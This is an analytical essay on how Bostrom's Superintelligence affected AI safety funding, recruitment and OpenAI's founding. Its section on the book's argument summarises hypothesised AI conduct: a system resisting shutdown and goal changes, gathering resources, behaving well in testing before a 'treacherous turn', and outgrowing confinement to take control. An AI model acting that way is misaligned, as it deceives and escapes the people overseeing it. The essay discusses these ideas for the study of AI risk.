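# What Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence Changed in AI Development, and Whether for Better or Worse

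## The book, and what it means to say that it changed something

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a professor at the University of Oxford. Oxford University Press published the hardback on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice of the book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By superintelligence Bostrom meant a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field. He concluded that catastrophe was a plausible result of building one unless people took special care, and he urged researchers to learn how to control such a system before anyone could build it.

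The book became a bestseller, and admirers credit it with bringing money, researchers and public attention to AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Critics say that it helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, and so intensified the race to build the systems Bostrom warned about. Both claims could be true, and both could overstate one book's influence. In July 2024 Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* credited it, more than any other book on the subject, with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Worries about AI did gain standing in those years, but the article does not address whether they would have done so without the book.

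### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

As a graduate student in the 1990s, Bostrom joined an online group of transhumanists, people who hope that technology will radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. His interest in extinction grew out of that hope. *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile in *The New Yorker* (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes his reasoning that if trillions of digital minds might thrive across the universe, then making the loss of that future even a tiny bit less likely matters more than almost any other good. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for threats that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

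In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave the university more than £70 million, but FHI's share paid for only a few people for three years, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, but the focus gradually shifted to AI. Around 2009 Bostrom was drafting a general book on existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology, and other topics. The AI chapter kept growing until he moved it into a separate file, which became *Superintelligence*. FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

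### The argument of the book

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins with several ways superintelligence could arise: AI software, the emulation of a human brain on a computer, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. Bostrom thought AI software was the most likely route. He also thought digital minds would have large advantages over biological ones, because their makers could copy them, edit them and give them more memory. He did not claim that a breakthrough was close, and thought it only "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century.

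Bostrom's next claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could in principle be brilliant and have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. People often misread the thesis. The Quillette article, for example, presents it as the idea that a machine's goals may conflict with human values, but the thesis only denies that good goals come with intelligence. To argue that this is dangerous, Bostrom adds that, in practice, a goal such as calculating pi is far easier to program than human flourishing or justice, and that a programmer in a hurry will pick the easier one.

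Bostrom argues that even a pointless goal can be dangerous. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The machine that calculates pi would calculate more digits if it had more computers, and it would stop if someone switched it off or rewrote its goal. So it has reasons to gather resources, stay switched on and protect its goal, without hating people or fearing death. Bostrom also lists better reasoning and better technology as intermediate goals. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that changes its own goals so that others will trust it in a bargain. But the general tendency is bad for humans, who use resources that the machine could use and who might try to turn it off.

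For a weak system none of this matters much, because people can stop it. The argument therefore needs a claim about power, which Bostrom bases on an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could start an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past some point the system itself supplies most of it, and then each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. Ability doubles at regular intervals if the difficulty stays constant and effort rises in proportion to ability, but growth stalls if the difficulty climbs fast enough. If growth is fast, the leading project might get so far ahead that no rival could catch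 it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and the winning system's goals would then shape the future.

He concludes from these steps that control has to come first. "It also looks like we will only get one chance," he writes in the preface, since a hostile superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it. Testing is less reassuring than one might expect, because a system with bad goals and enough understanding of its situation would behave well in the laboratory in order to be released. Bostrom calls its later change of conduct the treacherous turn. He uses the term "control problem" for the task of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend, much of which researchers now call alignment. He divides the possible methods into those that limit what a system can do, such as confining it, and those that shape its goals. He expects the limits to fail eventually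 against a system much cleverer than its keepers.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates out the easily overlooked premise that a superintelligence would be able to bring the Earth's resources under its control. The objections that the policy researcher Miles Brundage collected soon after the book's publication bear on that premise, and on the speed of growth behind it, more than on the two theses about goals. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* reports that the economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" covers many separate mental skills that can't all be improved at once, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI's future, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks,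 suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human brains. If Hanson is right, there may be more than one chance, though somebody still has to solve the control problem. Bostrom claimed only that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

The core of the case was already in print when the book appeared. Earlier writers had made parts of it for years, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), an article in *Minds and Machines*, had set out both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Brundage thought the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalism that came before it. Without the book, the ideas would still have been in print, but not as a single long, careful statement from a leading academic press.

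### Artificial intelligence in mid-2014

The book appeared during an upheaval in AI that it had not caused. Deep learning, a method that trains layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data, had improved greatly since about 2010, thanks mainly to bigger datasets and cheap video-game processors. It was beating older methods at recognising speech, identifying faces and translating text. In 2013 DeepMind, a British company that aimed to build general AI, published results from a system that had learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to raise its score. The system outperformed every earlier program on six of the games and reached superhuman scores on three. Weeks later Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars, and agreed to DeepMind's conditions that its work not be used for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research.

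Experts were misjudging the pace of AI progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures.

Very few people worked on AI safety. FHI did some of this work, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation co-founded by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most AI researchers who had thought about it were unmoved. Around 2009 a group of them met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped to run the discussion, later told Khatchadourian that the general mood was that this was interesting but academic, and was not going to happen. Within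 six years many prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Bostrom's book came out between those two events, but most of the deep learning revolution also took place then, so it is hard to say which of them changed people's minds.

### Counterfactual impact, sign, advance and fork

Saying that the book changed AI development means comparing the actual world with one in which Bostrom never published it. The difference between them is the book's counterfactual impact, which can be small even if the book contributed to something large. Suppose a woman phones the fire brigade about a burning shed while her neighbour is already dialling. The fire engine saves the house next door, but her call brought it there a few seconds sooner at most.

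The comparison depends on exactly what we remove. If we remove only the book's publication, Bostrom still has FHI, the 2012 article and a wide circle of contacts. The book's acknowledgements thank Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, among many others, for discussions that helped to clarify his thinking, so both men had talked with Bostrom before the book went on sale. Any effect those conversations had on their later decisions should be attributed to Bostrom rather than to the book.

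An impact also has a sign, meaning that it is good or bad on balance by some stated standard. A bypass round a village makes the streets quieter but reduces the shopkeepers' takings, so its sign depends on the standard used. For advanced AI, one standard is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Another is the welfare of people alive today, some of whom will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom notes in the book that this second, "person-affecting" view favours speed. The arrival of superintelligence five years early can therefore be a gain by this standard even if it is a loss by the first.

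Even with the standard fixed, it can be hard to tell whether an effect is good or bad. Bostrom writes that for many key quantities in this field "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". As an example, he gives the counterintuitive argument that starting to build superintelligence early would make people safer, because society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an early effort would take longer to succeed with cruder technology. If the book brought serious safety research forward by *a* years and the arrival of superintelligence forward by *b* years, it changed the time for preparation by *a* − *b* years. If research started three years earlier and superintelligence arrived one year earlier, there would be two more years to prepare. If superintelligence instead arrived four years earlier, there would be one year less.

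Some effects are advances, meaning that something happens earlier than it would have anyway. Suppose a councillor campaigns for a town library, and it opens two years sooner than it otherwise would have. If it draws 10,000 visits a year, the campaign produced 20,000 extra visits. If the town would otherwise never have had a library, and the building lasted forty years, the same campaign would have produced 400,000.

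A fork is an effect in which something happens that would otherwise never have happened. Suppose two strangers meet in the queue on the library's opening day, marry and have a child. On any other opening day they would have missed each other, and that child would never have existed. Unlike the extra visits, this effect does not stop after two years. An advance can cause a fork, as it does here. The book may have brought a debate forward and, in doing so, brought particular people together to found a particular company.

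In the last chapter, Bostrom argues that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having that information sooner. That value is small if nobody uses the result in the meantime. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds the complication of "replaceability". If one person solves a problem, whoever would have solved it later does something else instead, and a full account of the first person's impact has to include that other work. Applied to the book, this means asking what its readers, donors and recruits would have done with their time and money without it.

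Bostrom also holds that as long as scientific and technological work continues, people will eventually develop every important basic capability that is possible. On that view, no book could decide whether superintelligence is ever built, unless it helped cause a collapse or a permanent halt. It could still shift the date, which is an advance. It could also change who builds the system and how carefully they do it, and those effects may well be forks.

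### When removing one cause changes nothing

The obvious test of the book's impact, imagining what would have happened without it, fails when an event is overdetermined. Such an event has enough causes that removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Suppose a village needs £20,000 to mend the roof of its hall, and three households each give £10,000. Any two gifts would have covered the repair, so the village would still have mended the roof if any one household had given nothing. By the simple test, each household had zero impact, and their impacts add up to zero, even though the village could not have mended the roof if none of them had given.

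The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the credit in such cases. If the causes arrive one at a time, all the credit goes to the one whose arrival brings about the result. A cause's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. Three households can arrive in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The second gift always completes the sum, so the household that comes second gets the credit. A comes second in two of the six orders, BAC and CAB, so its share is one third. B and C also get a third each, and the three shares add up to the full credit for mending the roof.

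That is a fair way to divide credit, but it does not measure impact. If the roof cost £30,000 and the village needed all three gifts, removing any one household would leave the hall unrepaired, so the simple test would credit each household with the entire roof, three roofs in all. The Shapley value would still be a third each, as it would if the roof cost £10,000 and any single gift would do. A household can therefore get a third of the credit whether its gift was essential or made no difference. Comparing outcomes with and without the book is still the right way to judge whether the world is better off because Bostrom published, but a result of zero would not prove that the book was irrelevant.

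In practice the zero is rarely certain, because nobody knows that the other causes would still have produced the result. In the example of the £20,000 roof, suppose that B and C would each have given with probability *p*, independently of each other and of A. A's gift makes the difference when exactly one of the other two gives, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is zero if both were sure to give, 18 per cent at *p* = 0.9 and 50 per cent at *p* = 0.5. It falls back towards zero as *p* does, because A cannot pay for the roof alone. So an estimate of the book's impact has to include an estimate of how reliable the other causes were, and that figure alone can change the answer a lot.

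The causes may also depend on one another. If B gave only because A had asked, then removing A removes both their gifts, and the village has only £10,000 and a hall that still leaks. This kind of dependence makes the effect of *Superintelligence* hard to judge in practice. Three plausible causes of the growing respectability of AI safety are the book, the visible progress of deep learning, and public warnings from famous people. The book had no part in the progress of deep learning, but it may well have prompted some of the warnings, and a comparison with a world without the book must leave those warnings out too.

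### Which evidence deserves most weight

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the book, so any judgement of its impact rests on records and testimony of uneven quality. Documents from before July 2014 are the most useful because the book's publication cannot have caused them, so they show what was already under way. The 2012 article shows that Bostrom had already set out his two theses about goals, and the book's acknowledgements show that he was already in contact with Musk and Hassabis. Similarly, a 2013 letter in which a donor planned to fund AI safety would limit how much of that donor's funding could be credited to the book, even if many later tributes credited it.

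Statements made at the time come next. A review, message or announcement from 2014 or 2015 records what its writer thought before anyone knew how things would turn out. Brundage's early account of what the book added and how newspaper writers were misreading it is a good example. But praise for a book is weak evidence that it changed the reader's plans, because people also recommend books that agree with what they already think.

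Later recollections are weaker evidence, even from honest witnesses. People tend to remember a gradual change of opinion as a sudden conversion, and it is easy to credit that conversion to a famous book. Ough ran into this problem with the founding of FHI. According to institute lore, Bostrom won James Martin over at an Oxford dinner. Bostrom says there was no single turning point and can no longer recall which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

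Surveys pool many recollections, which makes them the only source for proportions, such as the share of people in a field who say a given book brought them in. They still rank a little lower, because they reach people who joined and stayed but miss those who left the field or who read the book and were not moved by it. A checkbox also leaves no room to ask what respondents would have done without the book.

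Claims by interested parties come last. Funders want to believe they backed a success, founders want to believe their motives were noble, and a company's opponents want to believe it betrayed those motives. Bostrom, as the book's author, has an interest too. In an interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he named three aims for the book: to draw attention to the risk, to break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. He considered the first achieved, since technical people, funders and influential figures in AI now took the risk seriously. His report of that change is believable, and independent accounts support it. He did not say how much of the change the book caused, and his interest would make him an unreliable judge of that.

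## Money: Open Philanthropy's change of mind and Elon Musk's gift

Donors left a fuller written record than any other group the book may have influenced. Almost nobody funded work on AI safety in 2014, but in 2026 Open Philanthropy alone expects to commit more than a billion dollars to it. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few senior people a large say over which causes to fund. Karnofsky, who led it, therefore had to be persuaded before it would fund AI safety on a large scale, and he wrote a detailed account of how he changed his mind.

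### Karnofsky's objection in 2012

Karnofsky first encountered the case for worrying about AI in 2007, through people who later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do the most good. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his long 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, describes how he accepted much of the argument but still would not act on it. He agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible and that there was no reason to assume it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's more specific claims, and he found hardly any qualified people who endorsed them. He concluded that the relevant experts probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. Some of MIRI's staff also seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which added to his doubts.

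By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would work as an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. He thought it might instead work as a tool, like route-planning software that displays a route and leaves the driving to a person. A tool has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. Friends in technical jobs found this intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely. He published the objection that year in a long critique of MIRI.

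The funder had held back despite knowing the argument. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists conversations in 2011 with MIRI and with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who was already a major MIRI donor. Karnofsky and two scientific advisers met MIRI again in 2013 to discuss its strategy. A book that only repeated the argument to him would probably have changed very little.

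### A change already under way

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly ignored the risks MIRI discussed, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. This counted against his theory that silent experts had good counterarguments. In January 2014 Open Philanthropy began a "shallow investigation", its term for a short first look at whether a cause deserves more attention.

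The most useful document dates from June 2014, the month before the book came out. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger (2014) described the risks that the organisation might fund work on, and put AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who seemed unworried, and he guessed that AI would get less money than the other two. But he had not seen credible researchers publish a rigorous assessment that justified their lack of concern, and he suggested that Open Philanthropy might pay for one. He also noticed that highly credentialed people were taking up the subject, and named Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

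Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he was considerably keener. He asked whether so few people worked on the problem because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing, or despite a reasonable chance that work would help. Two years earlier he had guessed the first, but now he guessed the second and wrote that "if so I hope to make this cause a priority".

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, though he doesn't say in which month. The book's publication can't have influenced the June note, but an advance copy could have. Any influence was probably small, since he thought the book's message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, though clearer and more careful.

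### What the book's reception added

Karnofsky calls the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it "the most dramatic update" of everything that changed his mind between 2012 and 2015. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it drew a good deal of praise, some of it from public figures. Russell publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unpersuasive, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

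The last two observations mattered most because Karnofsky had believed that experts silently held a decisive objection. If they had, a prominent book should have prompted them to state it, and Bostrom's points should not have been news to them. The book's publication in effect tested Karnofsky's theory, and the theory failed. That doesn't mean Bostrom persuaded him. Karnofsky had seen the book's argument before it came out and predicted that the book would flop.

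A calculation with invented numbers shows how Karnofsky's change of mind could be both well advanced by June 2014 and dramatic afterwards. Suppose that in June he thought it 60 per cent likely that the experts had no good counterargument, which is odds of 3 to 2, and that the reception he then saw was four times as likely if they had none than if they had one. The odds become 12 to 2, or about 86 per cent. This fits what he wrote, which was that he already leaned towards thinking they had none and that the reception made him confident enough to spend money.

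In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell took an Edge.org discussion of the book as broadly representative of the case against worrying, and found that case largely unconvincing. Following Russell, it complained that many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with negative emotions, when Bostrom's concern was a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. But it conceded that the speed of any move from subhuman to superhuman ability was highly uncertain, noting that chess programs took decades to get from the level of a strong club player to beating everyone. It also still thought that tools might arrive before agents. GiveWell needed Bostrom's most contested claims only to be plausible, with very large stakes and hardly anyone working on the problem.

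Karnofsky's account is a funder's recollection of his own decisions, but he quotes what he wrote in June 2014 and admits to having been wrong for several years, which doesn't flatter him. He also describes many influences besides the book. Over the same period he learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools, and both made it look hard to see inside a system and check its reasoning. MIRI became better run. He grew more sympathetic to effective altruists and to speculative long-term projects, and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI. The official summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), lists the book's reception alongside his better knowledge of AI researchers, reports from a conference in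 Puerto Rico, and "a variety of other fronts".

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's $10 million

The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, six months after the book appeared. Some later accounts wrongly date it to 2014, before the book could have influenced it. The host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014. Tallinn, FLI and a Cambridge research centre paid for it.

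Most of the programme was not about superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), separate sessions covered jobs and the economy, how to build human-level AI, and the law on autonomous systems. One three-hour session was about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Bostrom spoke in it alongside Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, who had helped to run the Asilomar discussion in 2009. The organising committee included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Several of these people had been interested in the long-term future of AI well before 2014, so they could plausibly have met without the book, though perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

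About 80 people came to the conference, and almost all of them signed the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Thousands more signed later. As the conference ended, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for such research, according to Conn's (2015) review of FLI's year. Some of the credit for the gift may belong to Musk's earlier conversations with Bostrom rather than to the book.

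Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation when it heard about the conference, and sent two people to it. Its next progress report, Open Philanthropy (2015), called the event "a major update" because the letter made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. But the letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying. It reasoned that if they did think so, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they did not, they had signed the letter without reading it closely, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so, and that was also a reason for concern. This reasoning looks suspicious because it supports concern either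 way, but it is not quite empty, since a refusal to sign or public disclaimers would have counted against concern.

FLI then distributed Musk's money through a competition. It offered $6 million in the first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy's staff, with help from their adviser Dario Amodei, read the proposals, decided that $6 million would leave several good ones unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The 37 winning projects ranged from teaching machines human preferences by observation to the economics of automation and human control of autonomous weapons. Much of the money went to people already in the field. MIRI won a grant, and Bostrom's new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre received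 $1.5 million, according to *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016). That was about a fifth of the round.

### AI safety spending from 2014 to 2026

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) gives the standard estimate of AI safety funding in the early years. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, plus a rough figure for researchers in companies. Nobody has continued his series on the same basis, so the table combines several series that count different things.

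| Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Whole field, almost all of it FHI and MIRI | Farquhar |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Whole field | Farquhar |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Whole field, more than 50 organisations | Farquhar |
| 2017 | about $9 million | Whole field, forecast | Farquhar |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist funders | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
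| 2022 | $73 million | Open Philanthropy only | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security, field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Main philanthropic funders together | Manifund |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving, expected | Coefficient Giving |
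| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Main philanthropic funders together, expected | Manifund |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which took the first from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the second from the foundation's grants database. The table leaves out that paper's estimate of very roughly $32 million a year for the safety teams at four AI companies. The totals for all the main funders are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They are a little too high because some funders give to others on the list and a few entries include other causes.

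Farquhar dated the growth of the field from the publication of *Superintelligence*, and spending almost doubled in each of the next two years. But the Puerto Rico money explains little of the first year's growth. Universities take months to pass a grant on, so Farquhar assumed that FLI's winners spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their money in 2016. The growth in 2015 came mostly from MIRI, whose existing donors may or may not have read Bostrom, and from the first few safety researchers inside companies. Some of the later increase came from several researchers moving from charities and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more to employ. Farquhar warned that their output may not have grown to match.

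The steepest rise in funding is very recent and has other stated causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes it to the expectation that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and cites fast progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software on their own, and the revenue of the leading companies. The foundation also wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donors. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about two hundred times what the whole field spent in 2014. The reasons for making these grants now would be the same if *Superintelligence* did not exist, though a reader of the book might well approve of them.

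### The grant to OpenAI

Some of the money went to people who were advancing AI as well as trying to make it safe. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its published explanation that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance.

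The foundation cared more about this partnership than about what the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, perhaps within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only worked on reducing risk, and it wanted a close relationship with OpenAI by then. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, but was no longer aware of a clear disagreement. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who both advised the foundation.

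The grant was very large for the field. By Farquhar's count, each yearly instalment of $10 million exceeded all spending on AI safety in 2016. Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to the whole cause by September 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, estimated that the OpenAI grant exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was respectability as a safety project. MIRI, whose ideas had started Karnofsky thinking about the subject, received $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017). The OpenAI grant, also spread over three years, was eight times the second amount.

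OpenAI already existed and had other large sources of income when it received this money. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant recalls that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman treated the grant as a welcome extra and would not have minded a refusal. This is only a recollection, but the foundation's own remarks about OpenAI's finances are consistent with it. Hoffman's concern about respectability is harder to dismiss, because a company can raise money elsewhere more easily than it can find a safety-minded funder to sit on its board.

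The grant means that the book's effects on donations and on the founding of companies can't be judged separately. The reception of *Superintelligence* helped to convince Karnofsky that AI risk deserved large sums, and the largest sum he then approved in the field went to a developer of advanced AI. The book deserves less credit for its influence on donors if OpenAI made the world more dangerous, and more if a safety advocate on the board made OpenAI more careful.

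### Did the new money displace other money?

A gift achieves less if it pays for something another donor would have funded. By early 2015 Karnofsky believed in the risk, but he feared that the events that convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the field no longer needed his money. In its report that spring, the foundation ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, partly because nobody knew what would be left to fund after Musk's gift.

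The competition for Musk's money gave a partial answer. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million from the start and required FLI to spread the money evenly over three years, which made one- and two-year projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy waited until it was fairly sure that the total would not rise, and persuaded some applicants to stretch their budgets over a longer period. It then concluded that the round would have been very unlikely to fund the extra projects without its help. It thought some of them would have found money elsewhere, but probably not most.

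Suppose other donors would have funded 40 per cent of those projects by value. The $1,186,000 then bought about $712,000 of research that would not otherwise have happened, and left the other donors with about $474,000 to spend on something else. Whether that money helped AI safety depends on how they spent it, which nobody recorded. The foundation had another reason not to mind replacing some of the other donors' funding. This was the first competition of its kind, and good academics who lost might never have applied again.

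In the following years, money stopped being the obvious shortage. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* states its conclusion in its title, and Farquhar worried in 2017 that new academic centres would be slow to hire. If a field has more money than people who can use it well, an extra million dollars mostly raises salaries or goes unspent. The later growth suggests this difficulty was temporary, but it still made the earliest donations less valuable than a simple total implies.

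Without the book, Open Philanthropy would almost certainly still have given away Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Its rankings from 2014 and 2015 suggest that some would have gone to preparing for pandemics and the rest to AI a little later, so the book largely moved this funder's money from one catastrophic risk to another.

### How much later the money would have come

Without the book, Karnofsky would still have been leaning towards the cause in June 2014, with an investigation open and a plan to ask mainstream researchers what they thought. Russell would still have been worried, and deep learning would still have been improving. But Karnofsky's strong words about the book's reception and Berger's doubts suggest that the book mattered, and a conference without it would probably have drawn fewer experts or met later.

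The timetable suggests that Open Philanthropy was waiting for more than the book. It made its first substantial AI grant in August 2015, thirteen months after publication. Karnofsky did not argue that the cause was an outstanding opportunity until 2016, after a commissioned survey of the field and a separate change of mind about how soon transformative AI might come. Those steps would have remained even if Open Philanthropy had been persuaded faster in 2014, and slower persuasion might have happened while they were under way.

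Three cases cover most of what could have happened:

- The investigation reaches the same answer through interviews and Russell's example, about six months late. This deserves perhaps 40 per cent, given how far Karnofsky had already moved.
- The conference happens later or attracts fewer well-known names, and the funder waits about a year longer than it did. This also deserves about 40 per cent.
- No event makes experts respond in public until the progress of AI does, which costs about three years. The remaining 20 per cent goes here.

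The average delay is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 years. The weights are judgements, and the average is most sensitive to the last one. Lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent and adding the difference to the first case reduces the average to 0.95 years. The delay to Musk's $10 million is less certain, because a single donor's gift might never have come without the book. The gift is about half of one per cent of what funders expect to give in 2026, so its importance lies in the people it brought into the field early.

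The amount of spending lost to a delay depends on how long the delay lasts. If each year's spending had arrived one year late from 2015 on, the total lost by the end of any year would be that year's spending minus 2014's, because the years in between cancel out. By the end of 2017, the loss would be about $9.1 million minus $1.75 million, or roughly $7 million. If the field were still a year behind in 2026, the loss would be about $1.8 billion.

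The larger figure is hard to believe. Coefficient Giving is expanding because of what AI systems can now do, and a foundation that had entered the field in 2016 instead of 2015 would have seen the same systems. Some of the delay could have lasted, because organisations need years to hire and train people, and more money can't replace that time. A reasonable range for the delay to the first substantial grants is six months to three years, with a little over one year as the best single guess. For spending in 2025 and 2026, the range is zero to about a year, and a few months is more likely than the full year.

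## Researchers: who entered the field because of the book

Money could help AI safety only if people wanted to do the work, and in 2017 just a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. In a field that small, a book that recruited ten people would have mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people in and around the field about what led them there. Neither survey separates *Superintelligence* from Bostrom's other writing, but both help set an upper limit on the book's share of the recruitment.

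### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well. Some worked on AI, others on pandemics or on the growth of effective altruism. The foundation had asked advisers in each field to name people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good, and who had mostly come to notice since 2017, so the sample was not random. Nearly nine in ten of those invited took part. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the respondents as fairly young and highly educated, with 39 per cent holding or working towards a doctorate and 61 per cent having studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities.

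The questionnaire took two or three hours and measured influence in several ways. Respondents first named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They could name anything, including a parent or a naturally altruistic character. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot", and the analysts converted these ratings into points from −10 to +10. Respondents also picked the three items that had helped them most. Finally, the analysts counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in their free-text answers.

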